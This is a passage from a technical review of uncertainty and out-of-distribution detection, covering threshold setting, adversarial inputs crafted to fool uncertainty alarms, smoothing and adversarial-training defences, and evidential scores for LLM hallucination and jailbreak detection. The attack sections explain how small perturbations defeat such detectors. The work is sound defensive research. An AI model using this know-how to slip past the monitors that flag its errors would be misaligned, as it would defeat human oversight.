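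|---|---|---|
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Evidential regression | 0.482 | 0.569 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 0.997 | 0.954 |

The figures are AUROCs. Red wine as a whole lies far from white wine, so distance is enough to detect it. At matched distance, the red wines still have unusual combinations of measurements, which the trained classifier can detect. The ensemble detects some of this difference because its members disagree more on red wine. A system that has to detect both kinds of shift may therefore need disagreement as well as distance, which requires extra forward passes.

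A new-data alarm doesn't measure how many of a model's answers are wrong. If a hospital replaces its scanner, the features of every image may change while the answers stay right. The alarm is still a good reason to check a sample of labels.

### Setting the threshold

Developers usually set an alarm threshold using only familiar data. For example, they compute the uncertainty score for 1,000 held-out familiar images and place the threshold so that 50 of them score above it. If future familiar images come from the same distribution, about 5% of them will cause false alarms, give or take roughly 1.4 percentage points of sampling error.

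This procedure doesn't control how many unfamiliar inputs go undetected. In the previous section's example, the training data have a standard normal distribution. An alarm for inputs more than 1.96 from zero has a false-alarm rate of 5% in every row, but its detection rate depends on where the OOD data lie.

| OOD data | Share detected | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −10 to 10 | 80% | 20% |
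| Normal, mean 2, standard deviation 1 | 52% | 48% |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 33% | 67% |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 0% | 100% |

It also doesn't control how many wrong answers get through, even on familiar inputs. Suppose the network is wrong on 40 of the 1,000 held-out images. If the score ranks the errors highest, all 40 are among the 50 images above the threshold, and none gets through. If the score is unrelated to errors, about two are above the threshold and about 38 get through. The developer can't distinguish these cases from the scores alone, because both have the same false-alarm rate.

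Controlling the error rate requires labelled data. With a labelled sample, the developer can pick the threshold that accepts the most inputs while keeping the error rate among them below a limit. Or, if a wrong answer is ten times as bad as referring an image to a person, the best rule is to refer the image whenever the probability of error exceeds 10%. This rule needs a calibrated probability. Vacuity and log density aren't probabilities of error, so the developer would first have to use labelled data to convert them.

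A threshold chosen in this way can still fail when the data change. In Mucsányi and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, corruption lowered accuracy to below 25%, yet the ability of most scores to rank wrong answers above right ones stayed almost constant. That sounds reassuring, but suppose a threshold rejects 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, both before and after the shift:

| Accuracy before abstention | Right answers accepted per 1,000 | Wrong answers accepted per 1,000 | Error rate of accepted answers |
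|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 720 | 80 | 10% |
| 25% | 225 | 300 | 57% |

The score separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before, but most of the accepted answers are now wrong. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the scores became worse at ranking errors as accuracy fell.

Developers can use a density threshold to reject unfamiliar inputs and a confidence threshold to reject ambiguous ones. If each threshold rejects 5% of familiar images, the two together reject between 5% and 10%, depending on how many images both reject. To estimate the error rate on inputs that pass both tests, someone has to label a random sample of accepted inputs from actual use. If a sample of 100 contains no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

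## Inputs altered to mislead the uncertainty signal

Evidence and feature density are both functions of the input, so anyone who can alter the input can alter the uncertainty signal. An attacker with access to the network can calculate how each pixel affects the score, then make many changes that are too small to notice but all push the score in the same direction. In tests from 2020, such changes defeated four kinds of single-pass network. Later defences have often needed extra forward passes, and the best-documented single-pass defence was tested against attacks on the label, not on the uncertainty.

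### How far a small change can move the features

The upper Lipschitz bound L₂, which limits how much a network can stretch distances, also limits this kind of attack. Changing an input by a distance ε moves its features by at most L₂ · ε. Suppose a detector flags anything more than 3 units from the nearest class mean, and the features of a shirt image lie 6 units away. If L₂ = 2, a change of length 0.5 moves them by at most 1 unit, so the detector still flags the image. If L₂ = 20, they could move by up to 10 units, so the detector may miss it. Spread evenly over a 32×32 colour image, a change of length 0.5 alters each of the 3,072 values by only about 2 brightness levels out of 255.

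In deep networks, the calculated bound is usually far too loose to be useful. It is the product of the largest stretch factors of all the layers, but one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, but the bound for the pair is 4. For ten such pairs, the bound is about a million, while the true factor is still 1. A bound that only covers inputs near a given one can be much tighter, and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) identifies such local bounds as crucial for better guarantees.

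Evidence can be even more sensitive to changes in the input than the features are. If the network computes evidence as the exponential of its raw output, raising a class's raw output by 3 multiplies its evidence by about 20.

### Three aims

| Attacker's aim | System that abstains when uncertain | System that raises an alarm about unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Change the label | Gives a wrong answer, unless uncertainty also rises | Stays silent, unless the input also looks less familiar |
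| Make a wrong answer look certain | Accepts an answer it should have referred to a person | Stays silent, even if the input is unfamiliar |
| Make a familiar input look unfamiliar | Withholds an answer that may be right | Raises a false alarm |

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, describe the second aim as an attack on a system's integrity and the third as an attack on its availability. In a hospital, for example, raising the uncertainty of every case could overload staff with unnecessary tests. The attacker doesn't need to know the right answers for either aim. To lower uncertainty, the attacker only needs to raise the score of whichever class the network already predicts.

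### Early hopes for detecting attacks

Researchers initially proposed uncertainty as a defence against inputs altered to cause wrong predictions. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) explains that they expected such inputs to have high uncertainty. In 2018, Sensoy and colleagues reported as a strength of evidential networks that their predictions became less certain as an attack lowered their accuracy. The same year, Lee and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance to detect attacks. Both groups tested attacks designed to change the predicted label but not to evade detection.

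In 2019, Malinin and Gales trained prior networks to give high uncertainty to attacked images. They also tested attacks meant to change the predicted label and avoid detection at the same time. These took more computation than attacks on networks with standard adversarial training, but this training doesn't rule them out. *AEGIS* (2026) still makes the broader claim that evidential learning improves the detection of attacks.

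### The evaluation by Kopetzki and colleagues

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested a posterior network, a reverse-KL prior network, Sensoy and colleagues' evidential network and a distilled ensemble. They used two image datasets and two tabular ones, and limited each change to an input to a length between 0.1 and 4. They ran label attacks, which were designed without regard to uncertainty, and uncertainty attacks, which directly raised or lowered differential entropy. The detector used differential entropy as its score, so the uncertainty attacks relied on knowledge of the detector.

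The first test was whether certainty still identified right answers after a label attack. On CIFAR-10, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 93% to 99% without an attack to between 8% and 38% with changes of length 0.5. This drop exaggerates the damage to the uncertainty scores because the attack also reduced the share of right answers, which is the area that a random ordering would get.

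The second test measured whether uncertainty could distinguish altered images from the originals. With equal numbers of each, a random score gets 50%. At length 1, the four networks scored between 33% and 49% on CIFAR-10. At length 4, the posterior network and the distilled ensemble scored 31%, close to the minimum of 1 − ln 2, or 30.7%, which occurs when every altered image is rated more certain than every original. The attack did not target uncertainty, but pushing an image deep into a wrong class also seems to have produced strong evidence for that class. The posterior network and the distilled ensemble were better at detecting a weaker, one-step attack, which may help explain the early optimism.

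The third test used the uncertainty attacks against OOD detection, with photos of house numbers as the OOD images for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Network | No attack | CIFAR-10 altered, length 0.2 | CIFAR-10 altered, length 0.5 | House numbers altered, length 0.2 | House numbers altered, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior network | 81.8% | 47.2% | 22.4% | 40.7% | 23.3% |
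| Prior network | 54.4% | 30.0% | 17.9% | 30.7% | 19.5% |
| Distilled ensemble | 82.8% | 59.2% | 28.9% | 57.2% | 20.8% |
| Evidential network | 80.3% | 45.4% | 21.7% | 46.5% | 34.6% |

The lowest values that Kopetzki and colleagues report, 15.4%, match what a completely reversed ranking would score on the full test sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 26,032 house numbers. A random ranking would score about 28% on those sets, so three of the four networks did worse than chance at length 0.5, whichever group the attacker altered.

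When the attacker altered the OOD readings in the electric-motor data, the posterior network's score fell from 74.5% to 32.1% with changes limited to length 0.5, but rose to 99.4% with a limit of 4. Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that the network's density estimate explains this apparent resistance to large changes. But a limit of 4 also permits every change allowed at 0.5, so the best possible attack cannot get weaker as the limit grows. The search must have missed stronger attacks at the limit of 4, perhaps because the density is almost flat far from the data and gives the search little direction.

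### Guarantees from noisy copies

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee against every change within a certain distance, even if the attacker knows the detector. It runs the network on many copies of the input with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. *Position* (2025) gives the guaranteed distance as

r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer, p₂ is an upper bound on the probability of the second most common answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the guaranteed distance is 0.64. Because the bounds come from a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level.

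Kopetzki and colleagues applied this method to the decision between "familiar" and "unfamiliar". It guarantees only that the decision won't change, so a certified decision can still be wrong. With σ = 0.5, the posterior network correctly certified every house number as unfamiliar, but it wrongly did the same for every CIFAR-10 image. The prior network certified no house numbers as unfamiliar. Adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training set, mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. Training on noisy images gave a better balance, with the posterior network correctly certifying 65% of CIFAR-10 images and 73% of house numbers.

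In the version published in 2021, Kopetzki and colleagues conclude that adversarial training has a minor effect and that median smoothing makes the networks significantly more robust. Median smoothing replaces the uncertainty score with its median over the noisy copies. If an attacker changes the input by a distance ε, the new median is guaranteed to lie between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) quantiles of the original noisy scores. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the 31st percentile of a shirt's uncertainty scores is above the alarm threshold, no change of that size can bring its median below the threshold.

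Smoothing requires several forward passes, on noisy copies of the input, instead of one. A 2020 alternative avoids the noisy copies by computing the range of values each unit could take if every pixel varied within a limit. This gives an upper bound on the network's confidence for all images within that limit of an out-of-distribution image, but Kopetzki and colleagues point out that the bound applies to softmax confidence, not to a Dirichlet score.

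In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) combine median smoothing with a second signal, the variation in a detector's score across the same noisy copies. They found that the score tends to vary more for OOD images than for familiar ones. Their method, ROSS, therefore treats a stable score as further evidence that an image is familiar, but only if the median score is already in the familiar range. Without that condition, an image with a consistently unfamiliar score would also be rated more familiar.

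Stoica and colleagues tested attacks that raised the score and attacks that lowered it, and report improvements of up to 40 AUROC points over earlier methods. Unlike a smoothing certificate, this experimental result depends on the strength of the attacks. They argue that the method resists attacks because it doesn't use gradients, but this argument is weak because an attacker can estimate the average effect of a change over many noisy copies. The strictest test would optimise the attack against the complete ROSS score, not only the base score that it smooths.

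### Conflict between views

Conflict-aware evidential deep learning (C-EDL) also examines several versions of an input, but adjusts the evidence instead of taking a median. Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, apply it to an evidential network after training. It works as follows:

1. Transform the input in several ways that should not change its label, and compute the Dirichlet parameters for each version.
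2. Measure how much each class's parameter varies between versions, relative to its mean.
3. Measure how far several classes have strong and similar support within the same version.
4. Combine the two measures and reduce the evidence when the conflict is high.

Parameters of 40, 42 and 38 for one class have a standard deviation of 4% of their mean, compared with 76% for another class with parameters of 60, 5 and 25. The second class would therefore add much more to the conflict.

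The next table shows the share of inputs that each method accepted after training on MNIST digits, with pictures of clothing as the OOD set. DAEDL adds feature density to an evidential network.

| Method | Familiar digits accepted | Clothing accepted | Attacked inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 96.6% | 2.5% | 52.2% |
| DAEDL | 95.2% | 3.0% | 28.7% |
| C-EDL | 94.2% | 2.0% | 15.5% |

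The ordinary evidential network had an AUROC of 0.966 for separating familiar digits from attacked ones, yet it accepted more than half of the attacks at this threshold. C-EDL cut that share by 70% while accepting slightly fewer familiar digits. In the slides that contain these figures, Barker and colleagues don't specify whether the attacker knew about the conflict measure. If the attacker didn't know, the 15.5% may be too optimistic, because an informed attacker could look for a change that has the same effect on every version. C-EDL also needs a forward pass for each version, although it avoids training several networks.

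### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes training more expensive but leaves prediction at one forward pass. Ledda and colleagues argue that it protects uncertainty as well as labels. In their two-class analysis, an ordinary network learns the true probability z, while an adversarially trained network learns

z − β(2z − 1)

where β is the strength of the attack. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the prediction falls to 0.74 and its entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.83 bits. They reason that an attacker then has further to go to reach a given low entropy. But this advantage may disappear in practice, because a developer who sets the threshold on familiar data will also set it higher if all the entropies rise. Attacks that raise entropy become harder for a different reason. In a two-class problem, entropy is highest at the decision boundary, and a robust network makes that boundary harder to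 reach. The analysis and experiments concern softmax entropy, so they don't contradict Kopetzki and colleagues' weaker results for Dirichlet scores.

Evidential networks pose an extra difficulty because their KL penalty affects how they respond to attacks. On CIFAR-100, Pandey and colleagues found that a stronger penalty raised vacuity under a one-step label attack. But they also found that adversarial training was sensitive to the penalty's size and could become ineffective.

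*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) introduces EV-AT, an adversarial training method designed for evidential networks. For each training image, EV-AT searches for the small change to the image that most alters the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters, then penalises the network for that alteration. If no log parameter changes by more than 0.1, the total concentration changes by at most 11% and each class probability by at most 22%. Training encourages this stability but doesn't guarantee it for new images.

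EV-AT was compared with six other adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10, using the entropy of the mean prediction to decide when to abstain. The main measure, AUGRC, is the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong, averaged over all levels of coverage. Averaged over clean and attacked images, EV-AT reached 71.8% accuracy and an AUGRC of 6.5%, compared with 70.3% and 7.7% for the strongest alternative. Among the older methods, better accuracy under attack often came with worse uncertainty estimates. For example, IKL-AT was more accurate than plain adversarial training but had a slightly higher AUGRC.

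AUGRC depends on accuracy as well as on the ranking:

AUGRC = (error rate)² / 2 + (1 − AUROC) · accuracy · error rate

For the results with basic data augmentation, this formula gives an AUROC for detecting errors under attack of about 0.97 for both EV-AT and plain adversarial training, and 0.93 for IKL-AT. EV-AT therefore outperformed plain adversarial training by making fewer errors (55.4% accuracy against 51.6%), and outperformed IKL-AT by better separating errors from correct predictions.

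These AUROCs are high partly because of the type of attack. Sournac and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks that try to change the predicted label. An image that has only just crossed a decision boundary has high entropy, so it is easy to abstain on. An attack that also lowered the entropy would test the abstention rule harder.

The evidential loss alone provided almost no protection. Without the penalty for altered parameters, average accuracy fell to 20.1%. Aiming the training attacks at the evidence made little difference. When Sournac and colleagues trained with ordinary label attacks instead, accuracy dropped from 71.5% to 71.3%, and AUGRC improved slightly, from 6.7% to 6.4%.

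## Evidence and density signals in language models

At each step of generating text, a language model solves a classification problem by using the text so far to assign a probability to every token (a word or part of one) in its vocabulary. Developers can compute evidence or feature density at each step, as they do for images. But a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, compared with ten classes in CIFAR-10, and an answer usually contains many tokens, so developers have to combine their scores. A token can also have a low probability merely because the same answer could begin equally well in another way, such as with "The capital" instead of "Paris".

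Familiar inputs are also harder to separate from unfamiliar ones, because a large model's training text covers so many subjects that few prompts clearly fall outside it. Many evidential studies avoid these difficulties by restricting the model's answers to the letters A to D on multiple-choice questions. They treat the dataset used for fine-tuning, a last round of training on a narrow task, as the familiar distribution.

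Single-pass signals are attractive because the usual alternative, generating several answers and checking whether they agree, is slower. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, timed both approaches on InternVL2.5-8B, a model that answers questions about images. One answer took 0.096 seconds. Scores based on ten sampled answers took about 0.9 seconds, while two evidential scores computed from a single answer took less than 0.005 seconds each. An evidential method can still use several sampled answers, though, as does the one in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* by Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues.

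### Why a confident prediction needs a large S

The usual evidential output adds one to the evidence for each class, so every Dirichlet parameter is at least 1. With K tokens, the parameters of all the tokens except the most likely one add up to at least K − 1. The largest parameter is therefore at most S − (K − 1). Dividing by S gives a limit on the highest probability:

p_max ≤ 1 − (K − 1)/S

To give one token a probability of 1 − ε, the network needs

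S ≥ (K − 1)/ε

| Classes | Smallest S for a probability of 99% | Highest possible vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (answer letters) | 300 | 0.013 |
| 10 (CIFAR-10) | 900 | 0.011 |
| 50,000 (a vocabulary) | 4,999,900 | 0.010 |

With a vocabulary of 50,000, S has to be about 5 million. Vacuity can never be much higher than ε, whatever the number of classes, so the evidence cannot be low when the prediction is sharp. Suppose a model completes both a common phrase and a place name it has seen only once, each with 99% probability. A useful measure of evidence would be high for the phrase and low for the name, but this Dirichlet has to be narrow for both.

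The bound comes from adding one to the evidence. The prior networks of Malinin and Gales avoid it because their parameters are exponentials of the logits and can be close to zero. Wang (2026), in *Decoupling Is Not Identification*, derives the bound and removes it by giving the network separate outputs for the mean m and for S, with αₖ = S · mₖ. The network can then combine a sharp prediction with a small S, but having separate outputs doesn't train it when to do so.

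### Comparing evidence with actual exposure

To test what evidential training teaches, Wang trained a small transformer to predict the next character of *Moby-Dick* from the previous eight. The training text had about a million characters and 511,526 different eight-character contexts. Wang counted how often each context occurred, so the model's exposure to each was known exactly.

One version of the network trained with a standard evidential loss. Another trained with an ordinary classification loss plus a penalty that pulled S towards the true count:

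(log S − log(4.8 + n))²

Here n is the number of times the context occurred, and 4.8 is the smallest S the network can output. Wang withheld the penalty from 20% of the contexts and tested the network on those, so it could not succeed by fitting their count labels directly. Wang still trained the network to predict the next character in these contexts.

A plain correlation between S and the count could be misleading, because a network may be more confident about contexts it has seen often. Wang therefore removed the effects of entropy and the highest probability before computing the rank correlation. Wang also tested pairs of contexts with the same predicted character and nearly the same confidence, where one had occurred at most twice and the other at least 20 times.

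| Test | Standard evidential loss | Count supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation between S and the count | 0.001 | 0.201 |
| Matched pairs in which the more frequent context got the higher S | 53% | 82% |
| AUROC of vacuity for contexts never seen in training | 0.508 | 0.772 |

Standard evidential training gave no signal of exposure beyond what confidence already gave. Both versions in the table had the separate output for S, but with the usual output, whose parameters are at least 1, the partial correlation was slightly negative (−0.036). This agrees with Shen and colleagues' argument that evidential losses pull S towards a target unrelated to the amount of data.

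The entropy of an ordinary softmax network detected unseen contexts no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.490. Wang stored the hidden features of 50,000 training contexts and scored each new context by its distance to the nearest one, which gave an AUROC of 0.769. Supervised vacuity matched this with 65 extra weights, while the distance score required storing at least 600,000 numbers.

Recognising unseen contexts did not help to find errors. The area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) was 0.515 for supervised vacuity and 0.283 for the same network's entropy. Vacuity was hardly better than a random ordering, which would score about 0.517 because the network was wrong 51.7% of the time. When Wang tuned a mixture of the two scores on validation data, the best weight for vacuity was zero. Contexts that had occurred in training accounted for 56% of the errors.

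S was also a poor estimate of the count itself. Most contexts are rare, so predicting one typical value for all of them gave a smaller error than the supervised network (0.304 against 0.575, in units of log S). The network was more accurate than this constant on contexts that had occurred at least 20 times, but its error there was still 0.963, or a factor of about 2.6.

The count penalty conflicted with the standard evidential loss. In a single run, a penalty strong enough to raise the partial correlation to 0.133 lowered accuracy to 33.6%, compared with 48.3% for the network that combined the penalty with the ordinary loss.

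This single-author experiment is narrow. It uses one novel and a small character-level model, with five training runs per method. The correlations cover only repeated contexts that were followed by the same character at least 90% of the time. Exact repetition is also a crude measure of evidence for a large model, which can learn a fact from many differently worded sentences.

A larger version of the test looks feasible. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) uses a public index that returns exact counts for the main pretraining text of OLMo-2 and Pythia in about thirty milliseconds per query. These counts understate exposure, because a copy with different punctuation doesn't match.

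### Evidential fine-tuning

Evidential fine-tuning replaces the softmax over the answer letters with evidence for each letter. Li, Rügamer and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning*, point out that the loss of Sensoy and colleagues can produce extremely large evidence for the right answer. Their method, IB-EDL, adds random noise to the evidence during training and penalises the information that passes through. This discourages very large evidence and adds less than 2% to the computation of the pretrained model. *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (2026), which uses IB-EDL as a baseline, draws 20 noise samples per training example and switches the noise off at evaluation.

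Li, Rügamer and colleagues report that IB-EDL outperformed other evidential and non-evidential methods across several fine-tuned language models. In *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, McNamara (2026) repeated the work with the open model Llama3-8B, fine-tuned on the four-option science questions of OpenBookQA. Accuracy and calibration were again competitive, but most of the apparent ability to detect unfamiliar questions came from a scoring mistake.

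The released code set K to 4 for the familiar questions and to 5 for ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two collections of science questions used as OOD sets, although 99.5% of the ARC questions have four options. Vacuity is K/S, so a question with S = 40 would get a vacuity of 0.100 if familiar and 0.125 if unfamiliar. In a separate demonstration, McNamara added an option with no evidence to the unfamiliar questions only, and the AUROC rose from 0.581 to 0.851. Adding it to both groups left the AUROC unchanged.

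Scoring every question with four options lowered the AUROC of IB-EDL from 0.961 to 0.596 on ARC-Easy and from 0.967 to 0.670 on ARC-Challenge. Vacuity did better on mathematics questions, which the original code had scored correctly. Its AUROC on them was 0.865 for IB-EDL and 0.918 for standard evidential training, so the information bottleneck did not improve detection. McNamara's independent implementation gave 0.723 and 0.898, each from a single run, so the exact values are uncertain.

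All these AUROCs measure how well a method detects unfamiliar prompts, not false answers. The low values on ARC don't prove that vacuity failed, because the ARC questions may resemble the science questions the model was tuned on. McNamara suggests treating ARC as near-OOD and mathematics as far-OOD. The wrong number of options appears to come from an older codebase, and it was carried over into at least one later method besides IB-EDL.

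### Taking evidence from an existing model

Other methods derive evidence from the logits of an already trained model. *LogTokU*, the method in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025), treats the largest logits at each step as evidence. It drops the rest of the vocabulary because most tokens have very low logits, which would add noise. The method scores one token at a time. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes that many methods combine token scores over sampled prompts or model parameters, which loses the advantage of a single pass.

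Ordinary training does not fix the overall level of the logits, so their sum is a weak guide to the amount of evidence. For example, logits of (4, 1, 0) and (14, 11, 10) give the same softmax probabilities, but the first set adds up to 5 units of evidence and the second to 35.

Logits are also unavailable for many commercial models. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trains a proxy model to reproduce the responses of such a model, then computes evidence from the proxy's largest logits. The score therefore depends on what the proxy has learned, which may differ from what the original model has learned even when both give the same answer.

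Chun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Transformation Network*, learn how to rescale the logits for each input. Their module, ETN, leaves the original model unchanged and works as follows:

1. A small network reads the model's last hidden state and outputs a distribution over a positive scaling factor.
2. ETN draws 20 factors from this distribution and multiplies all the logits by each one.
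3. A softplus function and a learned constant turn each set of scaled logits into Dirichlet parameters.
4. ETN averages the class probabilities over the 20 Dirichlet distributions.

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number keeps their order, so the model's answer stays the same. The 20 draws affect only the small calculation at the end, and the language model runs once.

Chun and colleagues tested ETN on Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions. They restricted the output to four letters and took the OOD questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. The correctness columns show how well each score separates right answers from wrong ones, and the other two show how well it separates familiar questions from unfamiliar ones.

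| Score | RACE, correctness | OpenBookQA, correctness | RACE against MMLU | OpenBookQA against MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, plain model | 97.1% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 89.8% |
| Highest probability, 20 dropout passes | 96.9% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 89.0% |
| Highest probability, ETN | 97.6% | 97.2% | 96.8% | 91.7% |
| Total concentration, ETN | 96.0% | 94.6% | – | – |
| Mutual information, ETN | – | – | 94.5% | 89.8% |

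ETN improved on the plain model's highest probability by 0.2 to 1.9 points. The correctness scores are high partly because the model is usually right, and even a random score would get about 90% on RACE. ETN's evidential scores did worse than its highest probability in every column, so the gains seem to come from better-scaled probabilities rather than from evidence as a separate signal. Chun and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits are largely empirical, and that the success of a single scaling factor may reflect limits in evidential training.

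IB-EDL did less well in this comparison, with 86.0% accuracy on RACE against 89.5% for the plain model. Its total concentration scored 92.7% at separating right answers from wrong ones. Fine-tuning again on a small set may have caused overfitting, which ETN avoids by leaving the model unchanged.

### Learning from a sampled teacher

Distillation gives the Dirichlet a target based on real disagreement between predictions. Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, applied it to Mistral 7B, an open language model, on four text-classification tasks. One teacher ran the model on the same text with several differently worded prompts, and another sampled different values for some of the model's weights. One student learned to output a Dirichlet that fitted the teacher's sampled probabilities, and a second learned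 only their average through a softmax.

The Dirichlet student was 11 to 36 times faster than the prompt ensemble. On Yahoo Answers, a set of questions sorted into ten topics, it took 268 seconds instead of 9,852. The softmax student ran at almost the same speed, so the speedup comes from replacing many passes with one, not from the Dirichlet. Nemani and colleagues report that the students matched their teachers in accuracy and the quality of their uncertainty estimates, on both familiar and unfamiliar text.

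The student can only learn to reproduce the teacher's uncertainty estimates. A prompt ensemble measures how much the answer depends on the wording of the instruction, and all its members share the same gaps in knowledge. The OOD comparison also changes the number of classes. McNamara points out that Nemani and colleagues took a model trained on Amazon reviews, which have two classes, and tested it on Yahoo Answers, which has ten topics. Maximum entropy is 1 bit with two classes and 3.3 bits with ten, so uncertainty may rise because there are more classes.

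### Failures of vision-language models

Huang and colleagues' method needs no training. It uses the last linear layer of a vision-language model, where each hidden feature raises or lowers the score of each possible output. The method treats a positive contribution as evidence for the output and a negative one as evidence against it. It then combines this evidence using Dempster–Shafer theory, the theory of evidence that subjective logic builds on.

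Evidence of e units gives a belief of 1 − exp(−e). For example, 2 units give a belief of 0.86 and leave 0.14 uncommitted. Conflict is high when the same output has strong evidence both for and against it. Ignorance is the sum of the amounts left uncommitted by the evidence against each output, so it is high when there is little such evidence. Both scores are averages over the answer's tokens.

Huang and colleagues tested four models with up to about 8 billion parameters on four kinds of failure. Hallucinations here are wrong answers about the objects in an image or the relations between them. Jailbreaks are inputs designed to make a model produce harmful content. The table gives AUROC averaged over the four models.

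| Failure | Conflict | Ignorance | Token entropy | Semantic entropy, ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.742 | 0.629 |
| Jailbreak | 0.757 | 0.665 | 0.722 | 0.668 |
| Image altered by an attacker | 0.836 | 0.861 | 0.674 | 0.636 |
| Unfamiliar style or image quality | 0.894 | 0.948 | 0.666 | 0.561 |
| Average | 0.812 | 0.783 | 0.701 | 0.624 |

The best baseline overall, a detector built for jailbreaks, averaged 0.707. Every row, including the one for unfamiliar images, shows how well a score separates wrong or harmful answers from acceptable ones. The study therefore tested whether scores detect errors on unfamiliar images, not whether they detect that the images are unfamiliar. Most questions were multiple-choice or yes-or-no, and only some of the jailbreak tests called for longer text.

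Results vary widely between models, which the averages don't show. For hallucinations in InternVL2.5-8B, conflict reached only 0.611, while token entropy reached 0.755 and ignorance 0.768. On unfamiliar images, ignorance reached 0.999 for two of the models. These were yes-or-no questions, so ignorance may have scored this high just by distinguishing "yes" from "no", which would be enough if nearly all the wrong answers were "no". Separate results for "yes" and "no" answers would settle this.

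Asking the models to report uncertainty worked badly. Huang and colleagues added the option "None of the above" to the hallucination questions and told the models to choose it when unsure. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it less than 5% of the time, although it had answered about 27% of the original questions incorrectly.

### Distance and density in hidden states

A density method needs a reference set, and for a language model the choice of that set determines what the distance measures. In 2023, Jie Ren and other researchers applied relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren had helped to develop, to the hidden states of summarisation and translation models. They used it to detect unfamiliar inputs and for selective generation, which means withholding outputs that are likely to be poor. The documents and sentences these models had trained on were a natural reference set.

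For general-purpose models, researchers often measure distance from the training examples of a particular task. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses this distance to predict hallucinations, or false answers. It averages the hidden states over the generated tokens and measures how far the average is from the centre of the task's training examples. The relative version uses a broad collection of text as its background. Another version combines an answer's rank by distance with its rank by a probability-based score.

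Averaging the hidden states can hide a single bad token. Suppose an answer has 20 independent tokens, each with one feature that normally has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a wrong date has a value of 10. The average has a standard deviation of 0.22, and the wrong date moves it by 0.5, or 2.2 standard deviations. Scoring each token before averaging makes the bad token easier to detect. The average squared distance is normally about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.32, and the wrong date raises it to about 6.

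*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) scores tokens in this way and then averages their distances. It takes its reference tokens from high-quality answers rather than pretraining text, on which a model's performance would probably be uneven. A short distance then means that a token resembles those in good answers, so the score measures truthfulness more than familiarity. A falsehood common in the training text could still get a large distance, but developers first need answers that someone has judged for quality.

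Developers with labelled answers could also train a classifier on the hidden states. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes SAPLMA, which does this, alongside Mahalanobis distance. Unlike a density fitted only to good answers, a classifier learns from false statements as well as true ones, so it has examples of the errors it should detect.

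Plain Mahalanobis distance was poor at detecting unfamiliar prompts in one recent comparison. The supplement to *Evidential Transformation Network* (ETN, 2026) reports that its AUROC for separating MMLU questions from either RACE or OpenBookQA was 54%, barely above chance. Using ETN's highest predicted probability as the score gave AUROCs of 88% and 83%, respectively. Feature collapse may be part of the reason, since a model fine-tuned to choose among four letters can discard much of what distinguishes one subject from another.

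Chun and colleagues also tried two distance-aware output layers, DUQ and SNGP, on the same language model. DUQ's accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. SNGP separated OpenBookQA from MMLU better than ETN did (area under the precision-recall curve of 94.7% against 91.7%), but it answered only 40% of the OpenBookQA questions correctly, compared with ETN's 89%. Chun and colleagues suggest that both layers have too many parameters for the small set of examples used to fit them.
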